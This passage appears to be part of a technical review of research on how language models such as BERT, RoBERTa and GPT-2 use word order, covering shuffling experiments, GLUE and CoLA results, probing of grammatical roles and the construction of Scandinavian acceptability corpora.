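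In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) considered how a model should handle scrambled text in natural language inference, where the first sentence may imply the second, contradict it or do neither ("neutral"). A model that treats scrambled text as meaningless should always answer "neutral". One that fails to decipher it should spread its answers evenly over the three labels. A bag-of-words model would always give the same answer as before the scrambling, and the real models came closest to this.

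Their best-known figure is weaker evidence than it seems. For 98.7% of the examples in MNLI, a large inference dataset, RoBERTa gave the correct label to at least one of 100 shuffles. But a classifier that picked one of three labels at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries. The team did show separately that the models' outputs differed significantly from uniform guessing.

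Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, used a clearer measure, the share of all answers that stay the same. They sorted the words of a sentence alphabetically, reversed them, or shuffled them until no original neighbours were still adjacent, then gave the result to a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Their tasks included SNLI, another inference dataset, but not CoLA.

| Answers unchanged (%) | MNLI | SNLI | QQP | MRPC | SST-2 |
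|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | 79.1 | 82.6 | 88.3 | 81.1 | 83.3 |
| Reversed | 76.9 | 75.1 | 86.8 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Shuffled | 79.4 | 81.1 | 88.4 | 80.4 | 84.8 |
| Expected from guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

These shuffles separated every pair of neighbouring words, yet 80 to 88% of the answers on QQP, MRPC and SST-2 stayed the same. The earlier study, whose shuffles could leave some neighbours together by chance, found a similar 83 to 84%. Individual words must therefore be enough to produce most of these answers.

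Recurrent networks were no more sensitive to the damage than transformers. Across the study's nine kinds of damage, some of which deleted or replaced words, two recurrent models kept 74% and 76% of their answers on MNLI, compared with 72% for RoBERTa and 67% for BERT. Recurrent networks do not need position embeddings, so weak position embeddings cannot be the whole explanation.

People found the damaged text much harder. Crowd workers called 94% of the shuffled sentences incomprehensible, compared with 8% of the untouched ones. Gupta and colleagues asked workers to do the inference task on 450 damaged examples, reconstructing the sentences as best they could. The workers chose the correct label 35% of the time, compared with 77% for intact examples. Some of the damaged examples were also missing words, so people might do better on sentences that were only shuffled.

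However, an unchanged answer is not always a mistake. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, argue that word order often repeats information the words already provide. A reader can make sense of "Is chasing two balls the cat" because cats chase things and balls do not, but in "Sam beats John" only the order shows who won.

They estimated how easily a model could recover the order of each sentence's words, and compared this with the stability of RoBERTa's answers. Answers were more stable when the order was easier to recover, although the interval for the overall effect (−0.09 to 3.67) just includes zero. On SST-2 the answers hardly ever changed, however hard the order was to recover. On RTE they were close to random for the sentences whose order was hardest to recover.

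An unchanged answer is therefore more suspicious in some tasks than in others. An SST-2 classifier can reasonably give the same answer for a scrambled film review. An unchanged answer is harder to justify when a QQP classifier calls two questions duplicates even though the words of one could equally well form a different question. Pham and colleagues found that most answers also stayed the same when they swapped two nouns, which often changes a sentence's meaning.

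### What the classifiers rely on

For SST-2, the team looked for the most influential word in each sentence using LIME, which hides random sets of words and estimates how much each word adds to the classifier's confidence. RoBERTa classified "the film 's performances are thrilling" as positive with a confidence of 1.00 in its original order and in three shuffled ones, because the word "thrilling" is enough to decide the answer.

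Pham and colleagues then took the 523 sentences that RoBERTa had classified correctly in all five shuffles and looked up the most influential word of each in a dictionary of positive and negative words. The dictionary contained 300 of these words. All 174 positive words came from positive sentences, and 119 of the 126 negative words came from negative sentences. They conclude that a single word could predict the label of at least 60% of SST-2's development sentences.

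The direct evidence covers only 293 of the 523 sentences. The method also makes this result more likely, because LIME selects the word that did most to push RoBERTa towards its answer. All of these answers were correct, so the word selected from a positive sentence was always likely to be positive. Even so, the stability of the answers fits the idea that a few emotive words determine most of them.

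In QNLI, the classifiers rely partly on matching words between the question and the passage. One question asked how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions, and the passage contained the words "Phillips managed Apollo from January 1964". RoBERTa gave the correct positive answer with 96% confidence even when the question was shuffled to "Apollo the Phillips How missions long did manage?"

The team traced this matching to particular attention heads. RoBERTa has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. For each positive example that kept its answer through five shuffles, the team looked for the head whose three strongest links from question to passage joined the most similar words, such as "manage" and "managed". In 58% of all positive examples, they found a head that linked three matching pairs. Only 15 heads appeared in this role, and three of them accounted for 87% of the cases. The same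 three heads did most of the matching in QQP, RTE and MRPC, probably because all of these classifiers started from the same pre-trained RoBERTa.

When the team switched off the 15 heads, accuracy on the 5,000 QNLI test examples fell from 100% to 75.54%. Switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 96.96%. This result is stronger evidence than the attention weights alone, because it shows the classifier's answers depend on these heads. But word matching may not explain the whole drop, since all 15 heads are in the first seven layers and later layers may use their output for other purposes. Random heads from the same layers would have made a fairer comparison.

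The team also used LIME to measure how much shuffling changed the importance of individual words. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average importance of a word fell by 0.036 on CoLA and 0.019 on RTE. It changed by only 0.008 on the other four tasks, so a word in a shuffled film review or question mattered about as much as it did in the original.

The CoLA figure is harder to interpret. The team measured importance only in examples that stayed correct, by the original labels, through five shuffles. This rule excludes nearly every acceptable sentence, because the classifier rightly changed its answer when the words were shuffled. The remaining examples must therefore be almost entirely sentences that were unacceptable from the start. One likely reason for the fall is that a single word causes the problem in "Maryann should leaving", whereas many words are out of place in a scrambled sentence.

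### Fine-tuning on shuffled words as well

A classifier fine-tuned only on normal sentences has had no chance to adapt to shuffled ones. Hessel and Schofield (2021), in *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, gave BERT and RoBERTa that chance by shuffling the words in both the fine-tuning and the test data. Both models had been pre-trained on unshuffled text. For comparison, the last row of the table shows a bag-of-words classifier that uses GloVe word vectors.

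| | CoLA (MCC × 100) | RTE | QQP | MRPC | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, normal order | 50.7 | 68.4 | 89.1 | 82.8 | 92.6 | 90.6 |
| BERT, shuffled | 14.3 | 60.4 | 87.5 | 75.2 | 86.7 | 86.2 |
| RoBERTa, normal order | 58.8 | 69.9 | 88.8 | 86.6 | 95.8 | 92.9 |
| RoBERTa, shuffled | 10.4 | 58.8 | 87.5 | 76.6 | 85.5 | 86.8 |
| GloVe bag of words | 0.0 | 54.1 | 79.1 | 73.4 | 80.0 | 72.1 |

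All columns except CoLA show accuracy. CoLA again stands out, as BERT loses over 70% of its score on it but less than 5% on QNLI.

When the test sentences are shuffled, the low CoLA score means something different, because each label still describes the original sentence. The classifier has to predict from the shuffled words alone whether the original was acceptable. Sometimes the words are enough, since no order of "Maryann", "should" and "leaving" makes a good sentence. But "Mickey looked up it" and "Mickey looked it up" contain the same words and have opposite labels.

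The scores of 14.3 and 10.4 show that a classifier needs word order to recognise other kinds of error as well as errors of order. CoLA's published examples suggest that errors of order are only a fifth or a quarter of its unacceptable sentences, but the classifier mostly cannot detect the rest from the words alone. With about 1,060 test sentences, the difference between BERT and RoBERTa here is too small to matter.

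On most of the other tasks, shuffled BERT still did much better than the GloVe classifier, for example by 14 points on QNLI. Pre-training evidently gives BERT more than a list of word meanings, perhaps including some ability to put shuffled words back in a likely order. Hessel and Schofield also compared the vectors inside the pre-trained models for the same words in intact and shuffled sentences. Their similarity declined in later layers but stayed far above chance throughout.

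### Training models to use word order

Several teams have tried to make models more sensitive to word order. Before the usual fine-tuning, Pham and colleagues trained RoBERTa to tell real sentences from copies with two randomly chosen words swapped. They got the idea from CoLA, where the classifiers were already sensitive to word order, and applied it to the other five tasks.

| Task | s, usual training | s, with extra step | Accuracy on normal text, usual training | Accuracy on normal text, with extra step |
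|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 0.38 | 0.72 | 72.20 | 73.21 |
| MRPC | 0.32 | 0.54 | 87.25 | 87.31 |
| SST-2 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 94.50 | 94.22 |
| QQP | 0.25 | 0.46 | 91.12 | 91.19 |
| QNLI | 0.18 | 0.35 | 92.57 | 92.71 |

Sensitivity rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2, but accuracy on normal text hardly changed. The largest gain, one point on RTE, is about three of its 277 development examples. Al-Negheimish and colleagues object that even the retrained models answered shuffled examples far better than chance, with 82% accuracy on QNLI, for example.

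Wang, Bi and colleagues (2019), in *StructBERT*, built word order into pre-training instead. They shuffled the three words in 5% of trigrams and trained the model to restore them, alongside the usual guessing of masked words. A second new task trained it to recognise the order of sentences. On CoLA, they reported three gains:

| Starting model | Measure | Without new tasks | With new tasks | Gain |
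|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller version | Development accuracy | 80.9 | 85.8 | +4.9 |
| BERT, larger version | Test MCC × 100 | 60.5 | 65.3 | +4.8 |
| RoBERTa, several models combined | Test MCC × 100 | 67.8 | 69.2 | +1.4 |

The first gain is in accuracy and the other two are in MCC, so they are not directly comparable. For the smaller model, the team also tested each new task separately. Without the word-order task, CoLA accuracy fell from 85.8 to 81.7, so most of the gain depends on that task. Removing it changed the scores on five other tasks by less than half a point each.

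The gain on CoLA shrank when the starting model was RoBERTa, which had already been trained on much more text. On RTE, StructBERT scored 13 points higher than the larger BERT but 0.9 lower than RoBERTa. Most of the 13 points probably come from fine-tuning on MNLI before RTE, which Wang and colleagues did with StructBERT. BERT itself scored 70.1 without an extra step of this kind and 80.1 with one, compared with 83.1 for StructBERT.

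A gain on CoLA also need not come from practice with word order, as the ten points from replaced-token detection show.

El Mesbahi and colleagues tried a different task, called token reordering. They hid the positions of half the tokens and trained the model to predict which token followed which. The table compares two versions of BERT, one trained only to predict masked words and one also trained on token reordering, after fine-tuning on different amounts of CoLA.

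| CoLA training sentences | Masked words only (MCC × 100) | With token reordering (MCC × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| 128 | 11.1 | 18.7 |
| 256 | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| All | 57.3 | 58.4 |

Token reordering helped most when labelled sentences were scarce. With the full training set, the gain of 1.1 was about the size of the variation between runs. The RTE score also rose, by 0.8, but scores on the other six GLUE tasks fell by 0.2 to 1.4 points. Training on word order has improved CoLA scores in all of these comparisons, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the starting model and the number of labels. Scores on other tasks have changed only slightly, with some rising and others falling.

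A different remedy is to let the classifier reject damaged inputs. Gupta and colleagues tried three ways of doing this on their five datasets. Rejecting every answer below a confidence threshold caught only 29 to 58% of the damaged inputs, because the model's confidence on them was so high. Training the model to be uncertain about such inputs before applying the threshold caught 89 to 99%. Adding "invalid" as an extra label, and training on damaged examples with that label, caught 95 to 100% but lowered accuracy on normal text by up to 1.9 points.

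Al-Negheimish and colleagues applied the extra label to CoLA, using 1-, 2- and 3-gram shuffles as the invalid examples. BERT then labelled 98% of 1-gram shuffles and about 92% of 2-gram and 3-gram shuffles as invalid. It also labelled 2.3% of intact sentences as invalid.

The method also had some benefit on text that was not shuffled. BERT's accuracy rose from 0.6% to 38% on inference examples designed to mislead classifiers that rely on shared words. In these examples, the second sentence repeats a run of words from the first but does not follow from it. For example, "The cat near the dog slept" does not imply "The dog slept".

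For acceptability judgements, however, the extra label is flawed because the training data marks every shuffle that differs from the original as invalid, even when the result is a good sentence. A classifier trained this way would learn to reject "Yesterday the cat slept on the mat" if that sentence came from a shuffle.

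## Recovering the word order from the words alone

A classifier may give the same answer after a sentence's words are shuffled because it ignores word order, or because the order adds little to the information in the words themselves. To distinguish these explanations, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, shuffled the words of a sentence, used GPT-2 to find their most likely order, and gave the result to a fine-tuned BERT. If BERT's score returns to normal, the words were enough to recover whatever BERT needed from their order.

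### Searching for the most likely order

A sentence of 20 different words has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, far too many to score one by one. The team's method, inference by iterative shuffling (IBIS), starts from a random order and improves it in small steps. The score of an order is its negative log-likelihood under GPT-2:

−log p(w₁) − log p(w₂ | w₁) − log p(w₃ | w₁w₂) − …

Each term depends on the probability that GPT-2 gives a word after all the words before it. A lower score means a more likely sentence. One search step goes as follows:

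1. Cut the current sentence at three, four or five points, which can include its two ends, and consider ways of rearranging the pieces.
2. Estimate the score of each rearrangement. The estimated cost of putting word wⱼ directly after word wᵢ is −log p(wⱼ | w₁…wᵢ), where w₁…wᵢ are the words up to wᵢ in the current order. GPT-2 has already computed these probabilities.
3. Take 128 of the most promising rearrangements and have GPT-2 score them properly.
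4. If the best of them has a lower score than the current sentence, keep it.

In the team's example, the current sentence is "mouse chased cat", with a score of 40.3. Cutting it at all four points and reversing the words gives "cat chased mouse". The estimate for this order is 27.3, but GPT-2's actual score is 39.5. That is still below 40.3, so the search accepts the move.

The estimate was wrong because it reused probabilities from the old sentence. For "mouse" after "chased", it used the probability of "mouse" following "mouse chased", but in the new sentence the preceding words are "cat chased". The method is therefore a heuristic. A rearrangement with a good estimate may turn out worse, and a good rearrangement may rank too low for GPT-2 to score it. The search also stops after 128 steps without improvement, even if a better order exists. The method still works fairly well because a word's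 probability depends mostly on the few words just before it.

On 2,416 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, the search found orders that GPT-2 rated slightly more likely on average than the originals, with a score of 5.19 per word compared with 5.22 (lower is more likely). So many of the remaining differences from the original text probably come from GPT-2's probabilities rather than from the search stopping too early.

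### Scores on restored sentences

For each GLUE task, Whitammer and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT on normal text 32 times, from different random starts. They tested it on the original sentences, on randomly shuffled ones and on sentences in the order the search found. The last column of the table gives the share of the performance lost to shuffling that the search recovered.

| Task | Original order | Random order | Inferred order | Loss recovered |
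|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (MCC × 100) | 58.2 | 0.4 | 39.2 | 67% |
| MNLI | 83.7 | 65.5 | 79.4 | 76% |
| QNLI | 90.7 | 74.8 | 86.4 | 73% |
| RTE | 64.8 | 56.5 | 64.8 | 100% |
| MRPC | 83.6 | 73.1 | 81.0 | 75% |
| STS-B (correlation × 100) | 88.3 | 82.1 | 87.8 | 92% |
| SST-2 | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 | 47% |

The other scores are accuracies. On most tasks, the inferred order brought BERT back to within about four points of its normal score, so the words alone contain most of the information needed for these tasks. BERT evidently does not restore the order by itself, or it would have done better on the random shuffles.

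The team draws a stronger conclusion, that bags of words account for at least 95% of BERT's accuracy on the inference tasks and 94% on SST-2. These percentages are the score on inferred orders divided by the original score. This measure is generous because a classifier gets many answers right by guessing. By the same calculation, randomly shuffled sentences account for 88% of the accuracy on SST-2. BERT's error rate on that task rose from 8.1% on the original reviews to 14.0% on those with inferred orders, perhaps because a misplaced "not" can reverse a review's meaning.

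CoLA is typical in the share of the loss recovered, but it stands out mainly because random shuffling reduces its score to zero.

### Why CoLA recovers only in part

Whitammer and colleagues call the large drop on CoLA unsurprising, since grammaticality depends on word order and many of the examples have no grammatical order. The lack of a grammatical order cannot explain much of the drop by itself. "Maryann should leaving" is unacceptable in every order, so its label remains correct whichever order the search picks. Such a sentence causes an error only if the search finds an order that BERT classifies as acceptable.

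Unacceptable sentences that the search can repair are a bigger problem. Given the words of "Mickey looked up it", a search for the most likely order should produce "Mickey looked it up". BERT should accept this sentence, but its answer counts as wrong because the repaired sentence keeps the original's "unacceptable" label. The opposite mismatch occurs when the search fails to restore the order of an acceptable sentence, as also happens with ordinary shuffling.

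An example with invented but realistic numbers shows how large these two effects could be. Suppose a classifier is given 700 acceptable and 300 unacceptable sentences, and a quarter of the unacceptable ones have only a word-order error.

| | Acceptable sentences accepted (of 700) | Unacceptable sentences rejected (of 300) | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 650 | 180 | 0.58 |
| The search repairs all 75 order errors | 650 | 140 | 0.46 |
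| It also spoils 30 acceptable sentences | 620 | 140 | 0.39 |

In this example, correct judgements of changed sentences are enough to produce the whole fall from 0.58 to 0.39. The real proportions are unknown, because Whitammer and colleagues report only the overall score. Mistakes by BERT may also have caused some of the fall.

The search's score of 39.2 on CoLA is much higher than the 14.3 that BERT reached in Hessel and Schofield's experiment after fine-tuning on shuffled sentences. In both cases the only input was a bag of words, and the target was the original label. The two methods scored almost the same on SST-2 (86.0 for the search and 86.7 for fine-tuning on shuffled text) and QNLI (86.4 and 86.2). The words of a CoLA sentence therefore contain more evidence about its label than BERT can extract from them directly. For example, once GPT-2 has put "Maryann", "should" and "leaving"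 in their best available order, the remaining fault is the wrong verb form, which BERT can detect as it would in a normal sentence.

### How much order is recoverable

The same team also tested GPT-2 on next-token prediction, the task it was trained on. GPT-2 received 50 tokens of web text, but without the order of the last few. Seven unordered tokens have at most 5,040 possible orders, so the team could score every one without a heuristic. GPT-2 ranked the true order first 83.0% of the time with seven unordered tokens, 94.0% with four, and 98.5% with two.

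GPT-2 could then use the inferred order to make its prediction. It predicted the next token correctly 38.1% of the time with the full order, and 36.3% of the time when it weighted all orders of the last seven tokens by their probability. When it gave every order equal weight, its accuracy was 14.3%. The most recent words usually matter most for predicting the next token, and a random order often moves them further back.

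These results probably overstate how well GPT-2 would do on unfamiliar text. The test passages came from a re-creation of its training data, so it may have memorised some of them. Many tokens are also pieces of words, which are easy to put back together, and the 43 or more tokens before the gap were in their normal order.

Word order is harder to recover in longer sentences. Whitammer and colleagues used BLEU to measure the overlap between restored and original Wikipedia sentences without punctuation. The BLEU score fell from 77.4 for sentences of 5 to 9 words to 31.4 for those of 40 to 49 words. Three people also compared 250 restored sentences with the originals. They judged that more than half of the sentences under 20 words had the same or a similar meaning, but this share dropped sharply for longer sentences.

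Some of the restored sentences were acceptable English but had a different meaning from the originals. In a sentence about a bet, the search changed "winner owes loser 50 dollars" to "loser owes winner 50 dollars". It also changed a "much-needed paper" that "fills a gap in the literature" into a paper that "fills a much-needed gap".

Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Language Re-generation*, found a similar effect of length when they fine-tuned small GPT-2 models to undo a full shuffle. The models restored about 23% of short sentences exactly, but only 1% of sentences averaging 47 words. The models had learned from shuffled text in pre-training, so they are a harder case than ordinary GPT-2. The team describes their output after a full shuffle as fluent even when it does not match the original. That seems too kind, since standard GPT-2 found this output far less predictable than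 normal text, with a perplexity of 1,398 compared with 129. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and lower is better.)

When nothing restores the order, shuffling can remove much of the usable information in words, even those far from the word a model has to predict. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) reports that shuffling all the words of earlier context removed 41% of its usable information at medium distance and 84% at long distance. Shuffling runs of three words removed less, 31% and 50%.

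### Subjects and objects

English usually relies on word order to distinguish a verb's subject from its object, but the meanings of the words are often enough. In "The chef chopped the onion", the chef is the one likely to do the chopping. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, measured how often this happens. They showed people the verb, subject and object from real English sentences in random order and asked which noun was the doer. People chose correctly about 89% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

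The experiment left out pronouns, which often reveal their role through their form, as in "they" and "them". About 85% of the original sample had a pronoun as subject or object, and the form settled the question in 66% of a smaller sample of those sentences. Using 88% as the rate of correct guesses elsewhere, the team estimated the overall share of clauses in which order is redundant:

0.15 × 0.88 + 0.85 × (0.66 × 1 + 0.34 × 0.88) ≈ 0.947

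This estimate covers only the relation between subject, verb and object. Reconstructing a whole sentence, with its prepositional phrases and subordinate clauses, is harder. People also did much worse on some clauses than on others, and did worst when the subject was inanimate and the object animate.

Models have the same difficulty when the meanings of the words don't indicate their order. Chen and colleagues trained a model to put shuffled sentences back in order and tested it on two sets of 1,000 simple sentences. It restored 94.8% of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", but only 50.6% of those like "Sam beats John", where both orders are equally plausible.

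Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, looked for the effect of word order inside BERT and GPT-2. They used probes, which are small classifiers that extract one kind of information from a model's vectors. Each probe classified a noun as a subject or an object from that noun's vector at one layer. They trained the probes on 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary sentences.

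They then divided the test nouns into two groups. A noun was typical if its role matched the prediction of a probe given only its stored word vector, without position or context. For example, "chef" would be typical as a subject, but "onion" would not. For typical nouns, the probes were accurate from the input onwards. For untypical nouns, they were usually wrong in the early layers, improved gradually, and became reliable only after the middle of the network. Because most nouns are typical, the average over all nouns would have hidden this change.

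Context includes both the other words in a sentence and their order, so the team also swapped subjects and objects to isolate the effect of order. "The chef chopped the onion" became "The onion chopped the chef", and a real sentence became "A hand raises her girl". Although both versions contain the same words, the probes on later layers classified the nouns correctly in each, so BERT and GPT-2 must have used order to represent the roles.

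The team also tested whether the models merely treated earlier nouns as subjects. They moved words by at most two places, which kept their rough position in the sentence, and trained new probes on the result. The probes performed close to chance for untypical nouns, so rough position is not enough to identify the subject. Such a small shuffle can still reverse the two nouns and leave no evidence of their original roles, so this result isn't necessarily a failure of the models.

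A model may make little use of information that a probe finds in it. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, object that Papadimitriou and colleagues' results may depend on whether the nouns are animate. Animacy cannot fully explain those results, since swapping two nouns does not change whether either is animate. But Lee and colleagues' own test, in which both nouns referred to people, suggests that the models use argument roles only weakly. They compared "which customer the waitress served" with "which waitress the customer served" and measured how unexpected the verb was. In BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, this swap had less effect than replacing one noun with a less suitable one. It had no effect in the smallest GPT-2, although one of that model's attention heads gave most of its weight to the correct subject.

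*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. All four represented "The lawyer saved the author" as more similar to "The author saved the lawyer" than to "The author was saved by the lawyer". People judged the similarities the other way round. This weakness need not lower a model's CoLA score, because all three sentences are acceptable.

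In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared how pairs of models, including recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, represent the similarities among sentences. When they altered the sentences for one model in a pair, changing who did what to whom reduced the pair's agreement much less than changing the logical scope, the part of a sentence that a word such as "not" or "every" applies to.

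### Shuffled context without fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can teach a classifier to rely on a few informative words, so it helps to test a pre-trained model directly. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) gave BERT 34 pairs of sentences from a psychological experiment and had it predict the last word of each pair. In one pair, a man catches a pass and scores a touchdown in the first sentence, and the second says that he enjoyed nothing more than a good game of something, where the expected answer is "football". Ettinger then shuffled the first sentence of each pair 100 times and left the second intact.

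| Expected word predicted (%) | First sentence intact | First sentence shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| BERT smaller version, first guess | 23.5 | 14.1 |
| BERT larger version, first guess | 35.3 | 17.4 |
| BERT smaller version, top five guesses | 52.9 | 36.1 |
| BERT larger version, top five guesses | 52.9 | 39.2 |

For the larger BERT, the number of correct first guesses fell from 12 of the 34 to about six. Pre-trained BERT therefore uses word order, even in a sentence that comes before the one it has to complete. Many of the items it still got right contained a word closely tied to the answer, such as "touchdown" for football or "checkmate" for chess. The sample is small, but this pattern fits the idea that order matters less when the words alone suggest the answer.

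Ettinger also tested reversed roles, using sentences like the one about the waitress and the customer. The larger BERT gave the suitable verb a higher probability in the correct order for 86.4% of items, but the difference exceeded one percentage point for only 43.2%. People were far more sensitive, with an average difference of about 23 points between the two orders.

### What redundancy explains

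Redundancy helps explain how a model can learn from billions of words and still handle order poorly. Pre-training optimises a model's average success at predicting words. If meaning reveals the roles in about nine out of ten clauses, a model can do well on this measure by learning which nouns usually go with which verbs. A larger corpus contains more clauses like "Sam beats John", but they remain a small share of the total, so getting them right improves the average only slightly. Average test scores can hide the same weakness, because most test sentences are also easy to understand without their order.

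Acceptability still depends on word order, even when the order adds almost nothing to the meaning. An English speaker who reads "chewed bone dog" knows that the dog did the chewing, and also that the words do not form an acceptable sentence. A classifier that recovers the intended sentence and accepts the scrambled one has made a mistake.

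## Swapping two words or deleting one

A full shuffle is an easy test for an acceptability classifier, because a model that rejects every sentence gets nearly all the shuffled ones right. Swapping two words or deleting one makes a harder test, because the edited sentence may or may not be acceptable and most of the other words stay in their usual order.

### Swapping two nouns

Pham and colleagues repeated their GLUE experiments, this time swapping only two randomly chosen nouns in each sentence. As in their shuffling tests, they used a test set with equal numbers from both classes, on which each classifier had 100% accuracy before the change, and kept the original labels.

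| Task | Accuracy, two nouns swapped | Accuracy, all words shuffled | Two nouns swapped, larger RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 71.75 | 50.69 | 70.80 |
| RTE | 85.86 | 75.69 | 82.29 |
| QQP | 86.90 | 83.19 | 87.13 |
| QNLI | 94.31 | 89.42 | 95.26 |
| MRPC | 96.51 | 83.89 | 98.54 |
| SST-2 | 97.78 | 84.04 | 98.24 |

The first two columns of figures are averages over BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. CoLA again has the largest fall, and its figure gives a rough idea of how many acceptable sentences the classifiers rejected after the swap. Suppose that every unacceptable sentence kept its "unacceptable" verdict, and let a be the percentage of acceptable sentences that the classifiers still accepted. Then

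(a + 100) / 2 = 71.75

so a is 43.5, and the classifiers rejected about 56% of the acceptable sentences.

That is the highest rate the accuracy allows, because some of the lost accuracy may come from originally unacceptable sentences that the classifiers accepted after the swap. For example, swapping the nouns in "The cats chases the mouse" gives "The mouse chases the cats", which a good classifier would accept. If the classifiers accepted 5% of the originally unacceptable sentences, they rejected only 51.5% of the acceptable ones. Some CoLA sentences also have fewer than two nouns, and Pham and colleagues do not explain how they handled these. If they left them unchanged, the rejection rate among sentences that did change was higher than the overall rate.

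### When a rejection is right

Swapping two nouns in an English sentence often makes it ungrammatical, because other words have to fit the nouns. Pham and colleagues, however, describe the noun swap as changing a sentence's meaning while its syntax remains correct. If that were always true, most of these rejections would be errors.

| Original | After the swap | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The cat chased the mouse. | The mouse chased the cat. | Acceptable |
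| The boys own the dog. | The dog own the boys. | Unacceptable: "dog" needs "owns" |
| Medea denied poisoning the phoenix. | Phoenix denied poisoning the Medea. | Unacceptable: "the" is now with the wrong noun |
| The woman saw herself in the mirror. | The mirror saw herself in the woman. | Unacceptable: "herself" does not fit "mirror" |
| The chef chopped the onion. | The onion chopped the chef. | Unacceptable by CoLA's standards |

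The last example is the most debatable because its grammar is fine, but an onion cannot chop anything. CoLA counts clashes of meaning as violations, and its builders labelled "The book read Bo" unacceptable in their test of subject, verb and object. A classifier trained on CoLA is therefore right to reject the onion sentence, although a linguist who separates grammar from plausibility would call it grammatical.

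Rejecting "The mouse chased the cat" is a clear failure. Pham and colleagues did not collect human judgements of the swapped sentences, so their results don't show how many of the rejections were failures of this kind.

Choosing sentences more carefully would make the test clearer. When Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped subjects and objects for their probes, they used only pairs in which both nouns were singular or both were plural, and they left out nouns that were part of a compound or a full name. If a CoLA classifier rejected a sentence swapped in this way, subject-verb agreement could not be the reason. Researchers would still have to remove sentences in which the swap turns an object into an impossible subject.

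On some of the other tasks, models are more likely to err by keeping an answer that should change. RoBERTa correctly found that a passage answered a question about how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions. Swapping two nouns changed the question to "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", which the passage doesn't answer, but RoBERTa still judged that it did, with 99% confidence. On SST-2, an unchanged answer is usually correct, because swapping two nouns seldom turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one.

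Pham and colleagues also tested RoBERTa on ANLI, an inference dataset on which it got only about half of the examples right. Of its correct answers, 74% stayed the same after a noun swap and 58% after a full shuffle. Harder examples made the classifier more sensitive to word order.

### Corpora made by swapping and deleting

Small edits are also an easy way to make acceptability data. A program can take sentences from ordinary text and label them acceptable, then make a small edit to a copy of each and label the copies unacceptable. *ScandEval* (Nielsen, 2023) used this method to build ScaLA, a set of corpora for Danish, Swedish, Icelandic, Faroese and the two written forms of Norwegian. Later versions of the benchmark, now called EuroEval, added English, German and Dutch.

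Each ScaLA corpus has 1,024 training sentences, 256 for validation and 2,048 for testing. The program damages a sentence by either deleting one word or swapping two neighbouring words. Doing this at random would produce many good sentences. Deleting "røde" ("red") from the Danish for "The red car is big", for example, leaves "Den bil er stor", which is fine. Nielsen therefore used the part-of-speech labels in the source texts to impose five rules:

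1. Do not delete adjectives, adverbs, determiners, numbers or punctuation.
2. Do not delete a noun or name that stands next to another noun or name.
3. Swap two neighbours only if they are different parts of speech.
4. Do not swap punctuation or symbols.
5. If the swap involves the first word, correct the capital letters.

These rules allow three deletions and four swaps in "The cat chased the mouse". All seven results are unacceptable, including "The cat the mouse" and "The chased cat the mouse". But the rules also allow changes that leave other sentences acceptable, such as deleting "that" from "I think that she left" or turning "She is here" into "Is she here", which needs only a question mark.

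Nielsen checked whether the original sentences were grammatical in only a random sample of the Danish data. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues found errors in both classes of the Icelandic corpus (*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, 2026). In one sentence, the program had deleted the noun from a phrase meaning "in this bill", leaving "in this", which is also grammatical in Icelandic.

Some of the supposedly acceptable sentences were faulty too. Much of the Icelandic text consists of parliamentary speeches, whose transcripts include notes such as "Speaker rings" in the middle of a sentence. In two cases, the program had reversed the words of such a note. A model that judged Icelandic perfectly would lose points on these faults, but the team did not test whether they affect the ranking of models.

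### Fine-tuned scores on swaps and deletions

*DaLA*, which presents a newer Danish corpus, argues that people rarely make the errors in ScaLA. It uses programs to introduce 14 common Danish mistakes into sentences, such as confusing the verbs for "lie" and "lay" or using an object pronoun as a subject. Automatic and human checks of 13 of these mistakes showed that, on average, about 96% of the altered sentences were unacceptable. The corpus also keeps some of ScaLA's swaps and deletions.

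The table compares four encoders after fine-tuning on each corpus. Scores are MCC × 100, with the reported margins of error.

| Encoder | ScaLA, Danish | DaLA |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small, Danish | 70.4 ± 2.7 | 65.4 ± 2.1 |
| ELECTRA-small, Nordic | 66.3 ± 4.0 | 64.5 ± 5.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, AI Sweden | 75.0 ± 2.8 | 71.5 ± 2.1 |
| DFM Sentence Encoder Large | 70.3 ± 4.6 | 74.2 ± 7.2 |

Three of the four did worse on the realistic errors, but most of the differences are within the margins of error. The best ScaLA score, 75.0, corresponds to judging about 87% of sentences correctly, since half of the sentences are acceptable. Some of the remaining mistakes may be due to incorrect labels.

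These scores are high for so little training data. BERT averaged 58.2 on CoLA's test set after fine-tuning on eight times as many sentences. The languages and models differ, so the comparison is rough. The two small models also benefit from ELECTRA's pre-training task, replaced-token detection, which raises acceptability scores.

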